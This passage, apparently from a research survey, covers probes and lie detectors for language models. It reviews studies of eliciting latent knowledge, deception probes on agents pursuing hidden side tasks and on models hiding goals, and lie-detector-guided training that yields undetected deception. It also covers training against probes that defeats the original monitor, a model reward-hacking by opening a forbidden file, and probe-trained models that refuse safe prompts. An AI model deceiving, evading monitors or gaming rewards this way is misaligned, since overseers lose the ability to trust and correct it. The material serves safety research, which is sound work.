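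Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while probes in later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's, which they could calculate without any of Bob's labels. They reported the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

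The ceiling, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, averaged an AUROC of 0.87. The floor, from a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers in his contexts, averaged 0.53. The best method ran the model on each question with "true" and then "false" as the answer, and gave the probe both sets of activations. It recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79, and 89% without the change in difficulty. Recovery ranged by subject from 40% for science questions to 92%, excluding two subjects where the floor and ceiling were too close together for a reliable figure.

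These tests were evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that labels on easy questions can help find the right one. They don't show that a few labels are enough, because each test involved up to 4,000 labelled examples. The fine-tuning had also taught the models the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and people could check even the hard questions. In the case that worries Marks, where the truth differs from what smart humans believe, fine-tuning wouldn't have taught the model the correct answers and people couldn't check them.

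*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger and colleagues, addresses the related problem of measurement tampering, as in Marks's example of the vault and its cameras. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger and colleagues trained models to predict several measurements of an outcome, then tested whether probes and fine-tuning could identify the true outcome after learning only from cases where the measurements were accurate. Unlike the quirky models, these models were not trained on the true outcomes, so a method could fail because the model had never represented the outcome.

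Roger and colleagues proposed building better benchmarks and training models that take actions, to measure success more directly. Other researchers repeated the Alice and Bob experiment on recurrent networks, an alternative to the usual design of language models, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). Instead of the name "Bob", later tests have used hidden goals, as in the models Cooney and colleagues trained, and agents that carry out long tasks.

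### Longer inputs in a product

A long input alone can make a probe fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The labels cover what a user asks for rather than whether the model is lying, but the probes work the same way as deception probes. The findings informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

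A basic linear probe averages its score over every token. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens scores +5 per token and appears in 899,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but any of the 899,000 ordinary tokens can then cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compared these approaches with one that takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. They trained all the probes below on short inputs only.

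| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Non-linear probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Non-linear probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. The probe that used ten-token windows needed less than 1/10,000 of the compute used to run the language model, because the activations it needs already exist. However, it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. When the probe classified the clear cases and about 8% of inputs were passed to the language model, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty was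 large.

Because almost all users are harmless, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting different types of error rather than fixing a single false-alarm rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a legitimate security question counted less than a missed attack, because such questions are rarer and more like attacks.

### What more labels buy

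A few hundred examples can be enough to train a probe to detect familiar kinds of lies, as the probes trained on 200 facts suggest, but detecting unfamiliar kinds seems to take many more. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They made most of these by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, followed by a yes or a no. A "yes" is false if the model's earlier answer was wrong, so the label follows from the conversation. They estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong.

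The researchers tested the probes on AI agents working on computer tasks, some of which had also been told to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's score when the inserted answer was "Yes" with its score when it was "No". For three large models, they varied the training set from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples, always drawing equally from the 28 sources. Performance improved with more examples and showed no sign of levelling off. Even the smallest set contained about 100 examples from each source, so this doesn't show how the probes would do with only a few labels.

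Training a probe on several kinds of deception doesn't always help when there are few examples in total. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any of their four tests.

Sparse autoencoders did not improve the probes when there were 1,000 training examples. On Gemma-2-27B, Moustafa and colleagues found that logistic probes on sparse features scored between 0.31 and 0.67 on the four tests, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 for probes on the ordinary activations. Sparse features might be expected to help when labels are scarce because a probe could use recognisable concepts instead of thousands of unlabelled directions, but this autoencoder had 131,072 features, far more than the number of training examples. The experiment did not test having a person select a few features first, as in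 SHIFT.

With the full dataset, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden side-task steps than Kimi K3, a strong open model that read the transcript. This comparison somewhat favours the probe because the language models weren't allowed to read the agents' private reasoning. The researchers also set each detector's threshold using the test data, and the agents were following instructions to misbehave.

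Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the same kind of hidden-goal models as Cooney and colleagues, with much better results. They asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and the lowest was 0.63. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that were visible in the model's reasoning, which probably made them easier to detect.

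Asking the models directly worked about as well as using a probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise finds that asking a censored model to classify its own answer detects its falsehoods well, although a probe is faster and uses less compute.

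One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied having this goal, but behaved normally with users on a free plan. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms, but it caught only 2% of them when the prompt described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal when it is acting as an assistant to free users. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would find almost no sign of the goal in its answers or the probe's scores.

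## Lie detectors that choose which answers people check

A probe that misses some lies can still save work by picking out the answers that people should read carefully. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied one such procedure, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Like *Telling FIBS*, the paper comes from FAR.AI. SOLiD is for developers who have cheap labellers whom a plausible lie can fool, and careful labellers who recognise lies but cost too much to use on every answer.

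1. Careful labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer fits a linear probe to the model's activations on these answers and chooses a threshold.
3. The probe scores a much larger set of answers. Careful labellers judge those above the threshold, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences between answers.

The model never receives the probe's score as a reward. The probe affects training only by deciding who judges each answer.

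### The labelling budget

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers and 1,000 of them are lies. The probe flags 90% of the lies (900) and 2% of the honest answers (180). Careful labellers check these 1,080 answers. The cheap labellers get the rest, including the 100 lies the probe missed. If the careful labellers had checked 1,080 random answers instead, they would have caught only about 108 lies.

The first row below shows this example, and the others change some of the numbers.

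| Share of lies | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Answers to check | Honest answers among them | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 1,080 | 180 | 100 |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 1,890 | 900 | 10 |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 288 | 198 | 10 |

Training the probe also takes careful labels. If it needs 300 examples of lies, and one answer in ten is a lie, people have to read about 3,000 answers to find them. Cundy and Gleave give the total as

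careful labels = n/f + N × (d·f + a·(1 − f))

where n is the number of lies needed to train the probe, f is the share of answers that are lies, N is the number of answers to label, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. In the first example this comes to 3,000 + 1,080 = 4,080. If lies made up only 1% of the answers, finding 300 of them would take about 30,000 labels, three times the number of answers the probe was supposed to help with. The method therefore saves labels on rare lies only when the larger set is very large.

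### Training an 8-billion-parameter model

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each example gives an AI assistant some background facts, including a sensitive one, and a question that touches on them. It also includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

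No people labelled answers for the training. The researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, so they used 5% of the examples to train the probe and set its threshold, and simulated both kinds of labeller on another 90%. They gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that the probe missed 2, and a lie that it flagged −1. The simulated labeller then chose a lie with reward R over the truthful answer with probability

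e^R / (e^R + e)

which is about 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. This is a pessimistic model of cheap labellers, since it assumes that they actually prefer lies.

On average, a lie earns 2 − 3d, where d is the detection rate. This is less than the reward for honesty when the probe catches more than a third of lies. So a model should become honest even at quite low detection rates, unless it can learn which lies the probe misses. In that case, it would earn more by telling those lies, however few there were.

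Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO). In GRPO, which is also used for GRAFT, the model generates answers and a reward model trained on the preferences scores them. DPO has no reward model and makes the preferred answer in each existing pair more likely, so the model doesn't generate its own answers during training. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive.

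| Algorithm | Probe's detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

These figures come from 100 prompts per model. The original model deceived in about 22% of its answers. Across all runs, GRPO produced mostly deceptive models when the detection rate was below about 70%, while DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. Training with a lie detector can therefore produce a model that deceives without being flagged. With GRPO this happened at detection rates well above one third, which suggests that the models learned which lies the probe missed.

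The result also depended on regularisation, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model, here a mostly honest version of the model fine-tuned on the preferred answers. GRPO subtracts β × KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. With a detection rate of about 68%, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a detection rate of about 91%, β mattered much less, and DPO models rarely deceived at any β the researchers tried.

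Training therefore produced an honest model when the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, when strong regularisation kept the model close to an honest reference, or when the model had little chance to explore. Cundy and Gleave recommend combining these conditions and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check the result. But they doubt that such strong regularisation is practical for the largest models, because developers increasingly use lower values of β. They also found that when the reward model was more accurate, the probe had to catch a larger share of lies to produce an honest model. If larger models learn better reward models, this kind of oversight could get harder as models grow.

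### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using five Llama 3 models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion). They trained the models with an algorithm similar to GRPO and adjusted β during training so that each ended up about equally far from its reference model. They counted a deceptive answer as undetected if the probe gave it less than a 99.9% probability of being deceptive.

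When the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of undetected deceptive answers fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was robust at detection rates of 80% and above, but at lower rates it depended on a single run of the largest model. The Qwen models showed a similar trend at detection rates of 90% and 99%, but no significant trend at 70% or below.

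The probes had an AUROC above 0.98 at every model size and generally improved with scale. At a detection rate of 90%, they raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of honest answers for all models above 1 billion parameters. As Cundy and Gleave had feared, larger reward models more consistently scored undetected lies above honest answers at detection rates of 80% and below.

The larger models nevertheless ended up more honest, partly because they started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in around 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%. Small models often invent facts, which the judge counted as deception. In a statistical analysis, the honesty of the reference model and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had effects of similar size on the final model. So the fall from 34% to 14% overstates how much the oversight itself improved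 with scale. But training did help the larger models when the detection rate was at least 90%, reducing their undetected deception below the reference model's level.

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that oversight through internal probes can keep pace with more capable models, as long as the probe's training data resembles the data used to train the model. They tested this condition by fitting probes to other datasets and setting each one's threshold to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false-alarm rates:

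| Data used to train the probe | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | not reported |

The trained models were about as honest with these probes as with the original one, but the labelling became expensive. In the example with 10,000 answers, careful labellers would have to check 3,870 honest answers instead of 180 if the false-alarm rate were 43%. When the researchers trained the probe on answers written by other models and used it on the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it also flagged more than half of the honest ones at high detection rates. Training the probe on the model's own answers mostly solved this problem.

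The researchers usually collected deceptive answers by telling the models to deceive, but the models also told some lies without being instructed to. Even a probe trained on a model's own answers missed most of these uninstructed lies, flagging only 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. An uninstructed lie had a 0.53 to 0.72 chance of scoring higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt, depending on the model and the probe's training data, compared with at least 0.90 for instructed lies.

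Many of the lies the probe missed relied on omission or soft wording, and a few disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken, and some of these answers may not be lies. But a cheap labeller is also likely to miss subtle omissions, so a developer would most need the probe to work in these cases.

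### Random checks, automatic rejection and reading the text

Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, so the probe flags almost half of the answers and SOLiD needs many careful labels. Cundy and Gleave calculated what would happen if the developer used the same number of labels for random checks. Labellers who check a random share of the answers catch the same share of the lies. With the rewards used here, lying earns less reward than honesty once they check more than a third of the answers. The table assumes 120,000 answers and a probe that catches 80% of lies, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in the first two rows and 5% in the last.

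| Share of lies | Lies used to train the probe | Careful labels SOLiD needs | Share of answers the same labels could check at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 | 46% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 | 34% |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 | 15% |

In the first case, which resembles the actual experiment, random checks would also have rewarded honesty more than lying. They might have worked better than SOLiD, because they are hard to exploit, like the random mistakes of Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors. In the second case random checks would barely be enough, and in the third lying would still earn more reward. SOLiD's advantage therefore depends on lies being fairly rare and the probe needing few examples. This comparison is only a calculation, since neither study trained a model using random checks.

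The probe in the third case is realistic. With only 300 labelled examples, Cundy and Gleave's probe could catch 80% of lies with 5% false alarms. They also tried a probe on 1,598 sparse-autoencoder features, chosen because their descriptions contained words related to deception. It did worse than the ordinary probe with about 3,000 examples and also with 300, so choosing features by keyword didn't help even when labels were scarce.

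A variant called SOLiD-Defer uses no careful labellers once the probe is trained and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, honest or not. This would save 48,600 labels in the first case above. Cundy and Gleave saw one model become much more deceptive with this variant at a detection rate of about 95%, and suspected that the false alarms had revealed too much about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this problem, even in a test where the probe flagged about half of the honest answers. At detection rates of 90% and above, both versions of SOLiD left roughly 10% to 20% of answers deceptive and undetected. On this evidence, a probe trained on about 3,000 labelled examples limited undetected deception nearly as well without tens of thousands of careful checks as with them.

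Neither study compared the probe with a detector that reads only the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such a detector to do better than the probe on DolusChat, because anyone who reads the background facts can see that a deceptive answer contradicts or conceals them. Both studies used a text-only detector, GPT-4o, to measure their results. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time in the first study and 86% in the second, where the comparison covered 50 answers. A probe takes much less compute to run, but a developer could use a language model like GPT-4o to choose which answers people check, without first collecting any labelled lies.

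Training a detector on labelled lies may not help much on unfamiliar cases either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies told by open models. On new kinds of cases, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat the detectors. A probe is most likely to have an advantage when the text doesn't reveal the lie, for example because the model is hiding something that isn't in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues want to test probes in such settings, but all the SOLiD experiments so far have used lies that a careful reader could check against the prompt.

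## Probe scores as a reward and as a training loss

SOLiD used the probe only to choose who judged each answer. Developers can also train a model directly on a probe's score, without anyone judging most of the answers. The score can serve as a reward, which makes some answers more likely than others, or as a loss, which also changes the activations the probe reads. Both can improve a model's behaviour, but a loss is more likely to stop the original probe from working.

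### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with harmful text 60% of the time and harmless text 40% of the time. A probe for harmfulness scores the harmful text +2 and the harmless text −1. The average score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

Training can lower the average by making the harmful text rarer. If its probability falls to 20%, the average becomes −0.4. But training can also leave the probabilities alone and change the model's activations on the harmful text until the probe scores that text −1 too. The average then falls further, to −1, even though the model still writes harmful text 60% of the time.

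Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write this distinction as a formula. In simplified form, if P(t) is the probability that the model writes text t and z(t) is the probe's score for it, a small training step changes the average score by

Σ z(t) · (change in P(t)) + Σ P(t) · (change in z(t))

When the probe score is used as a reward, training uses only the first sum. It treats each score as a fixed number and makes low-scoring texts more likely. When the score is used as a loss, backpropagation runs through it into the activations, which brings in the second sum. Changing the activations can improve behaviour, because the model computes its next words from them, but it can also lower the score without changing what the model writes.

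The result also depends on which model's activations the probe reads. If it reads a frozen copy of the original model, a given text always gets the same score. If it reads the model being trained, the score can drift as a side effect of other changes to the model, even when the developer blocks backpropagation through the score.

### Rewarding a model for fixing its errors

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Like Fel and colleagues, they work at Goodfire. They took about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, and sampled four long answers to each from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out about 5 million factual claims and checked each twice using web search. It judged 65% supported and 23% unsupported,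 and left the rest undecided.

The researchers then asked Gemma to keep, correct or withdraw each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and withdrawals. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the withdrawals took back the right part of the claim. The researchers trained two probes to predict these grades, one on 489,260 corrections and the other on 138,498 withdrawals. They trained two more to find claims in a text and to estimate whether each was false. All four probes were small attention networks rather than linear probes. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can replace an expensive grader during training, and gives little evidence about how well probes work when labels are scarce.

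Training repeated these steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The first two probes flag claims that are probably false.
3. The model makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim.
4. The other two probes score the corrections and withdrawals, while the original Gemma checks that they are readable and specific.
5. Attempts that beat the average for their claim become more likely.

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system uses the probes to flag claims as the model writes and picks the best of 32 attempts at each fix. After 360 updates, it produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model without the probes produced only 10% fewer. Inserting fixes while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added 35 percentage points, and the fixes themselves added the last 13. Using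 the same probes with the original model and its own untrained fixes reduced hallucinations by roughly 30%, so reinforcement learning contributed a little under half of the total reduction.

Training also made the model more likely to give up true claims, a side effect that the 58% takes into account but doesn't show separately. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept it 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, while the trained model almost never did. The reward gave nothing for keeping a claim, so the model learned to back down whenever it was challenged.

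Otherwise, the model changed little. It made about 63 factual claims per answer, as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original's, except for a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the first 300 updates would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search as the grader, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The $3,800 covers computing the rewards but not the labels needed to train the probes. The probes also beat a cheap grader that reads only text, in which Gemma graded its own attempts from 1 to 10. When each grader chose the best of 256 attempts at each fix, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's.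 However, the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same grades would be a fairer comparison.

### Pushing activations past a margin

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used far fewer labels and trained the model by backpropagating through the probe's score, a method they call probe-guided fine-tuning. They trained their harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety judgements, and gave each token the label of its whole answer. They tested the method on Mistral 7B Instruct, an early model with no training to refuse harmful requests, and on a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the direction responsible for refusing.

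At each update, the model responds to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe gives every token of its answers a score z, where positive means harmful. The loss for one token is

max(0, 1 + z)

A token that scores 2 has a loss of 3, and one that scores −0.4 has a loss of 0.6. The loss is zero for scores of −1 or lower, so training pushes the activations past the boundary by a margin but doesn't constrain where they go beyond that margin.

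Nothing in this loss requires useful answers, so the researchers added a second term:

total loss = average probe loss + β × KL

As in SOLiD, the KL term penalises drift from a reference model, here the original one. The researchers calculated it only on ordinary, harmless instructions, so it did not penalise changes in the model's responses to harmful ones. They set β to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

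The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features, where a token counts as harmless only if all 16 scores are negative. They also compared frozen probes with probes they kept training after every model update. The updated probes learned from the same 1,500 labelled answers, re-read by the current model, so this required no new labels.

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how much usable help they give. With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero but the harm score stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two kinds were still easy to tell apart, but the old boundary no longer separated them. Updated probes could follow the shift, and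 some turned by as much as 90 degrees during training. When Fel and colleagues used an updated linear probe, the harm score fell from 0.70 to 0.16 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 for Llama. Both models kept at least 95% of their original average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

Libon and colleagues compared the method with DPO on Mistral, using the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers for both. Training on probes gave lower harm scores at the same general ability when there were fewer pairs, but the two methods were about equal with 5,000 pairs. One would expect this pattern if the model already represents harmfulness and the probe only has to find it.

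The advantage also held for Mistral under two kinds of attack. One automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and the other begins the model's answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". On Llama, the probes did better against the second attack, but DPO did best against the first. Neither attack was designed to target probe training, and Libon and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed to defeat activation-based defences succeeded.

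### Recipes in place of refusals

In the versions of the trained models that the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model wrote that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for malicious code, it sometimes wrote a program that looked right but did nothing harmful. Many responses were broken text, such as a list of numbers with nothing after them, especially from Mistral.

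A low harm score can therefore mean that the model steered the request somewhere safe or that it stopped making sense. The loss can't distinguish between the two because it only penalises activations that resemble those of harmful text. The lack of refusals presumably made the models more robust to removal of the refusal direction, since they had not come to depend on refusing. When Libon and colleagues removed this direction from the standard Llama model, its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.76, while the scores of models trained with updated probes rose by at most 0.07.

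Training for honesty produced more coherent answers. The researchers fitted probes to the part of *Liars' Bench* where a model has instructions to deceive, and used them to train Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK. One was a request for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The original model cited invented whistleblowers and suppressed documents, while a trained model replied that the dinosaur was real and described the fossil evidence.

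The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with a set of non-linear probes and 75% with a set of linear ones, with no loss of general ability. All three results are inflated because the researchers chose the best version from each training run using the same 100 prompts on which they reported the results. Chance could also explain much of the difference between the three. The improvement is still notable because the probes had learned from a different kind of lie. A probe fitted to the *Liars' Bench* examples had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK even before training.

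### Fitting a new probe afterwards

Training against a probe might remove information auditors would later need. To check, Libon and colleagues discarded the probes used in training and fitted a new linear probe to the trained model's activations. They compared its AUROC on 500 unseen examples with that of a probe fitted in the same way to the original model.

| Model and property | Original model | Trained with one updated probe | Trained with 16 updated non-linear probes |
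|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A new probe could still detect each property almost as well as before. The same was true of the models trained with a single frozen probe, whose behaviour had improved much less (0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama). A good result on this check therefore shows only that the activations still differ between harmful and harmless text, not whether the training worked.

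Fel and colleagues also tested whether a probe already in use would still work after training, by applying the original probe, unchanged, to the trained model. After training with an updated probe, the original probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to 0.64 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama. A new probe reached about 0.85, so the information was still there. When they trained Mistral for 400 updates instead of 50, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

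Even a new linear probe can miss information. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located and erased the direction that carried an unwanted feature during training. When they did this every 20 updates or less often, the feature reappeared in another direction that a new linear probe could read. When they did it every 10 updates or more often, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a non-linear probe recovered the feature nearly perfectly.

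The network had learned to store something close to the product of the unwanted feature, u, and a useful one, c. Suppose u and c are each +1 or −1 at random, and the network stores c and u × c. Both stored numbers average zero whether u is +1 or −1, so no linear probe can tell the two cases apart. But a later layer can recover u by doing something close to multiplying the stored numbers, since c × u × c = u. This doesn't seem to have happened in the harmfulness experiments, where a non-linear probe improved on a new linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without any harm penalty.

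### The same aim without the gradient

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the score as a reward. They subtracted the average activation for safe answers from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. A frozen copy of the original model then read the trained model's text, and they scored the copy's activations along this direction. Each token's reward depended on its own score and the scores of the tokens after it, with later tokens counting for less. They followed Libon and colleagues' method for the training data and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

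The table gives their results on harmful and safe prompts that were not used to choose the settings or the versions tested. Each cell shows Mistral first and Llama second. For DPO, the preferences came from an automatic judge that read only the text.

| Training | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38 / 0.52 | 91% / 90% | 0.86 / 0.87 |
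| Updated probe as a loss | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Direction as a reward, frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The reward almost eliminated harmful help and left the original probe nearly intact. However, it made the models overcautious: Mistral failed to answer a third of the safe prompts. With longer training, the models produced moralising passages and repeated refusals, which earned low harm scores without being useful. DPO reduced harm less but caused almost no extra refusals and did the least damage to the original probe. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

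Blocking gradients through the score, rather than freezing the reader, preserved the original probe. With gradients blocked, a direction read from the model in training and recalculated after every update gave nearly the same results as a frozen reader. Letting gradients through damaged the original probe whether or not the researchers updated the one used for training. In the most direct test, they started with a penalty based on the frozen copy and added the margin loss on the trained model's own activations, which lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

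### A file the model must not open

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to stop reward hacking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on a version of the number game from the GRAFT experiments. The model reads the numbers from a file, but the prompt says only that the target lies within a certain range. A second file contains the exact target, and the model has instructions not to open it. A correct solution on attempt n earns

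0.8 + 0.2/n

which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second. Opening the forbidden file therefore pays. With ordinary training, the model went from opening it in about 15% of runs to opening it every time within ten updates.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on the highest probe score in each run, relative to other attempts at the same problem. A run one standard deviation above the average lost up to 0.4 points. They computed the score from the model in training, with or without gradients through it, or from Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model that stayed fixed. All three versions nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved at least 96% of problems without opening the file. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated worked in only one of three attempts.

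After 150 updates, the original probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 in the version with gradients, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 in the others. A new probe reached at least 0.97 in every version.

The models trained with a probe penalty also behaved better on chess puzzles that came with a forbidden file containing the best move. Every one of them opened the file in at most 0.4% of puzzles, compared with 30% for the original model and 99% for the model with ordinary training. With the larger model as the reader, the model trained with the penalty solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, while the original solved 26%.

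Two features of the setup make the result less impressive. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could learn this pattern and count as honest without solving the task as intended. A program can also detect whether the model opens a file, but the baselines did not include a simple penalty for doing so. A probe would be more valuable for hacks that a program cannot detect.

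### The case against training on internal signals

Some researchers think that developers should never train on interpretability signals. Libon and colleagues attribute this view to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 post on LessWrong. They worry that a model will learn to evade auditors' tools without behaving any better, and that developers will then lose their best means of noticing the problem. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that studying how to use internals in training is still reasonable, and Libon and colleagues agree.

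As the warning predicts, their own frozen probes indicated complete success while the model continued to help with harmful requests. Training with updated probes avoided that failure, but Fel and colleagues showed that it still ruined the original probe. The results with rewards make an absolute ban harder to defend, because behaviour improved and the original probe kept most of its accuracy. DPO, which doesn't use a probe, preserved the original probe slightly better still, so training on internals is worth the risk only if it does something that training on outputs can't.

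Earlier results on toxic language are also mixed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after a probe was used with DPO, but not after one was used with supervised fine-tuning. When the paper used a probe to limit how much toxicity increased during training on toxic data, the probe did no better than ordinary baselines, and the model partly evaded it. Wehner and Fritz point out that toxicity is easy to detect in text, so methods based on internals should have a larger advantage on problems like deception. That is plausible, but evasion would also be harder to detect on those problems.

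Fel and colleagues argue that the risk is manageable because a suitable probe can detect each kind of evasion they found. They don't claim to have found every kind, and they leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and longest training runs. The harmfulness experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted around 50 updates. Even a frozen reader may become less reliable if training continues long enough.

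Checking for evasion also takes labels. For harmfulness, auditors can reuse the same public dataset for each new probe, because a harmful text remains harmful whichever model processes it. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the trained model believes, which may have changed since the examples were labelled. An auditor would then need new labels to check whether the old probe had failed, and would have to collect them from a model that had been trained to score as honest on a probe.

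## Telling a model which concepts its decisions may depend on

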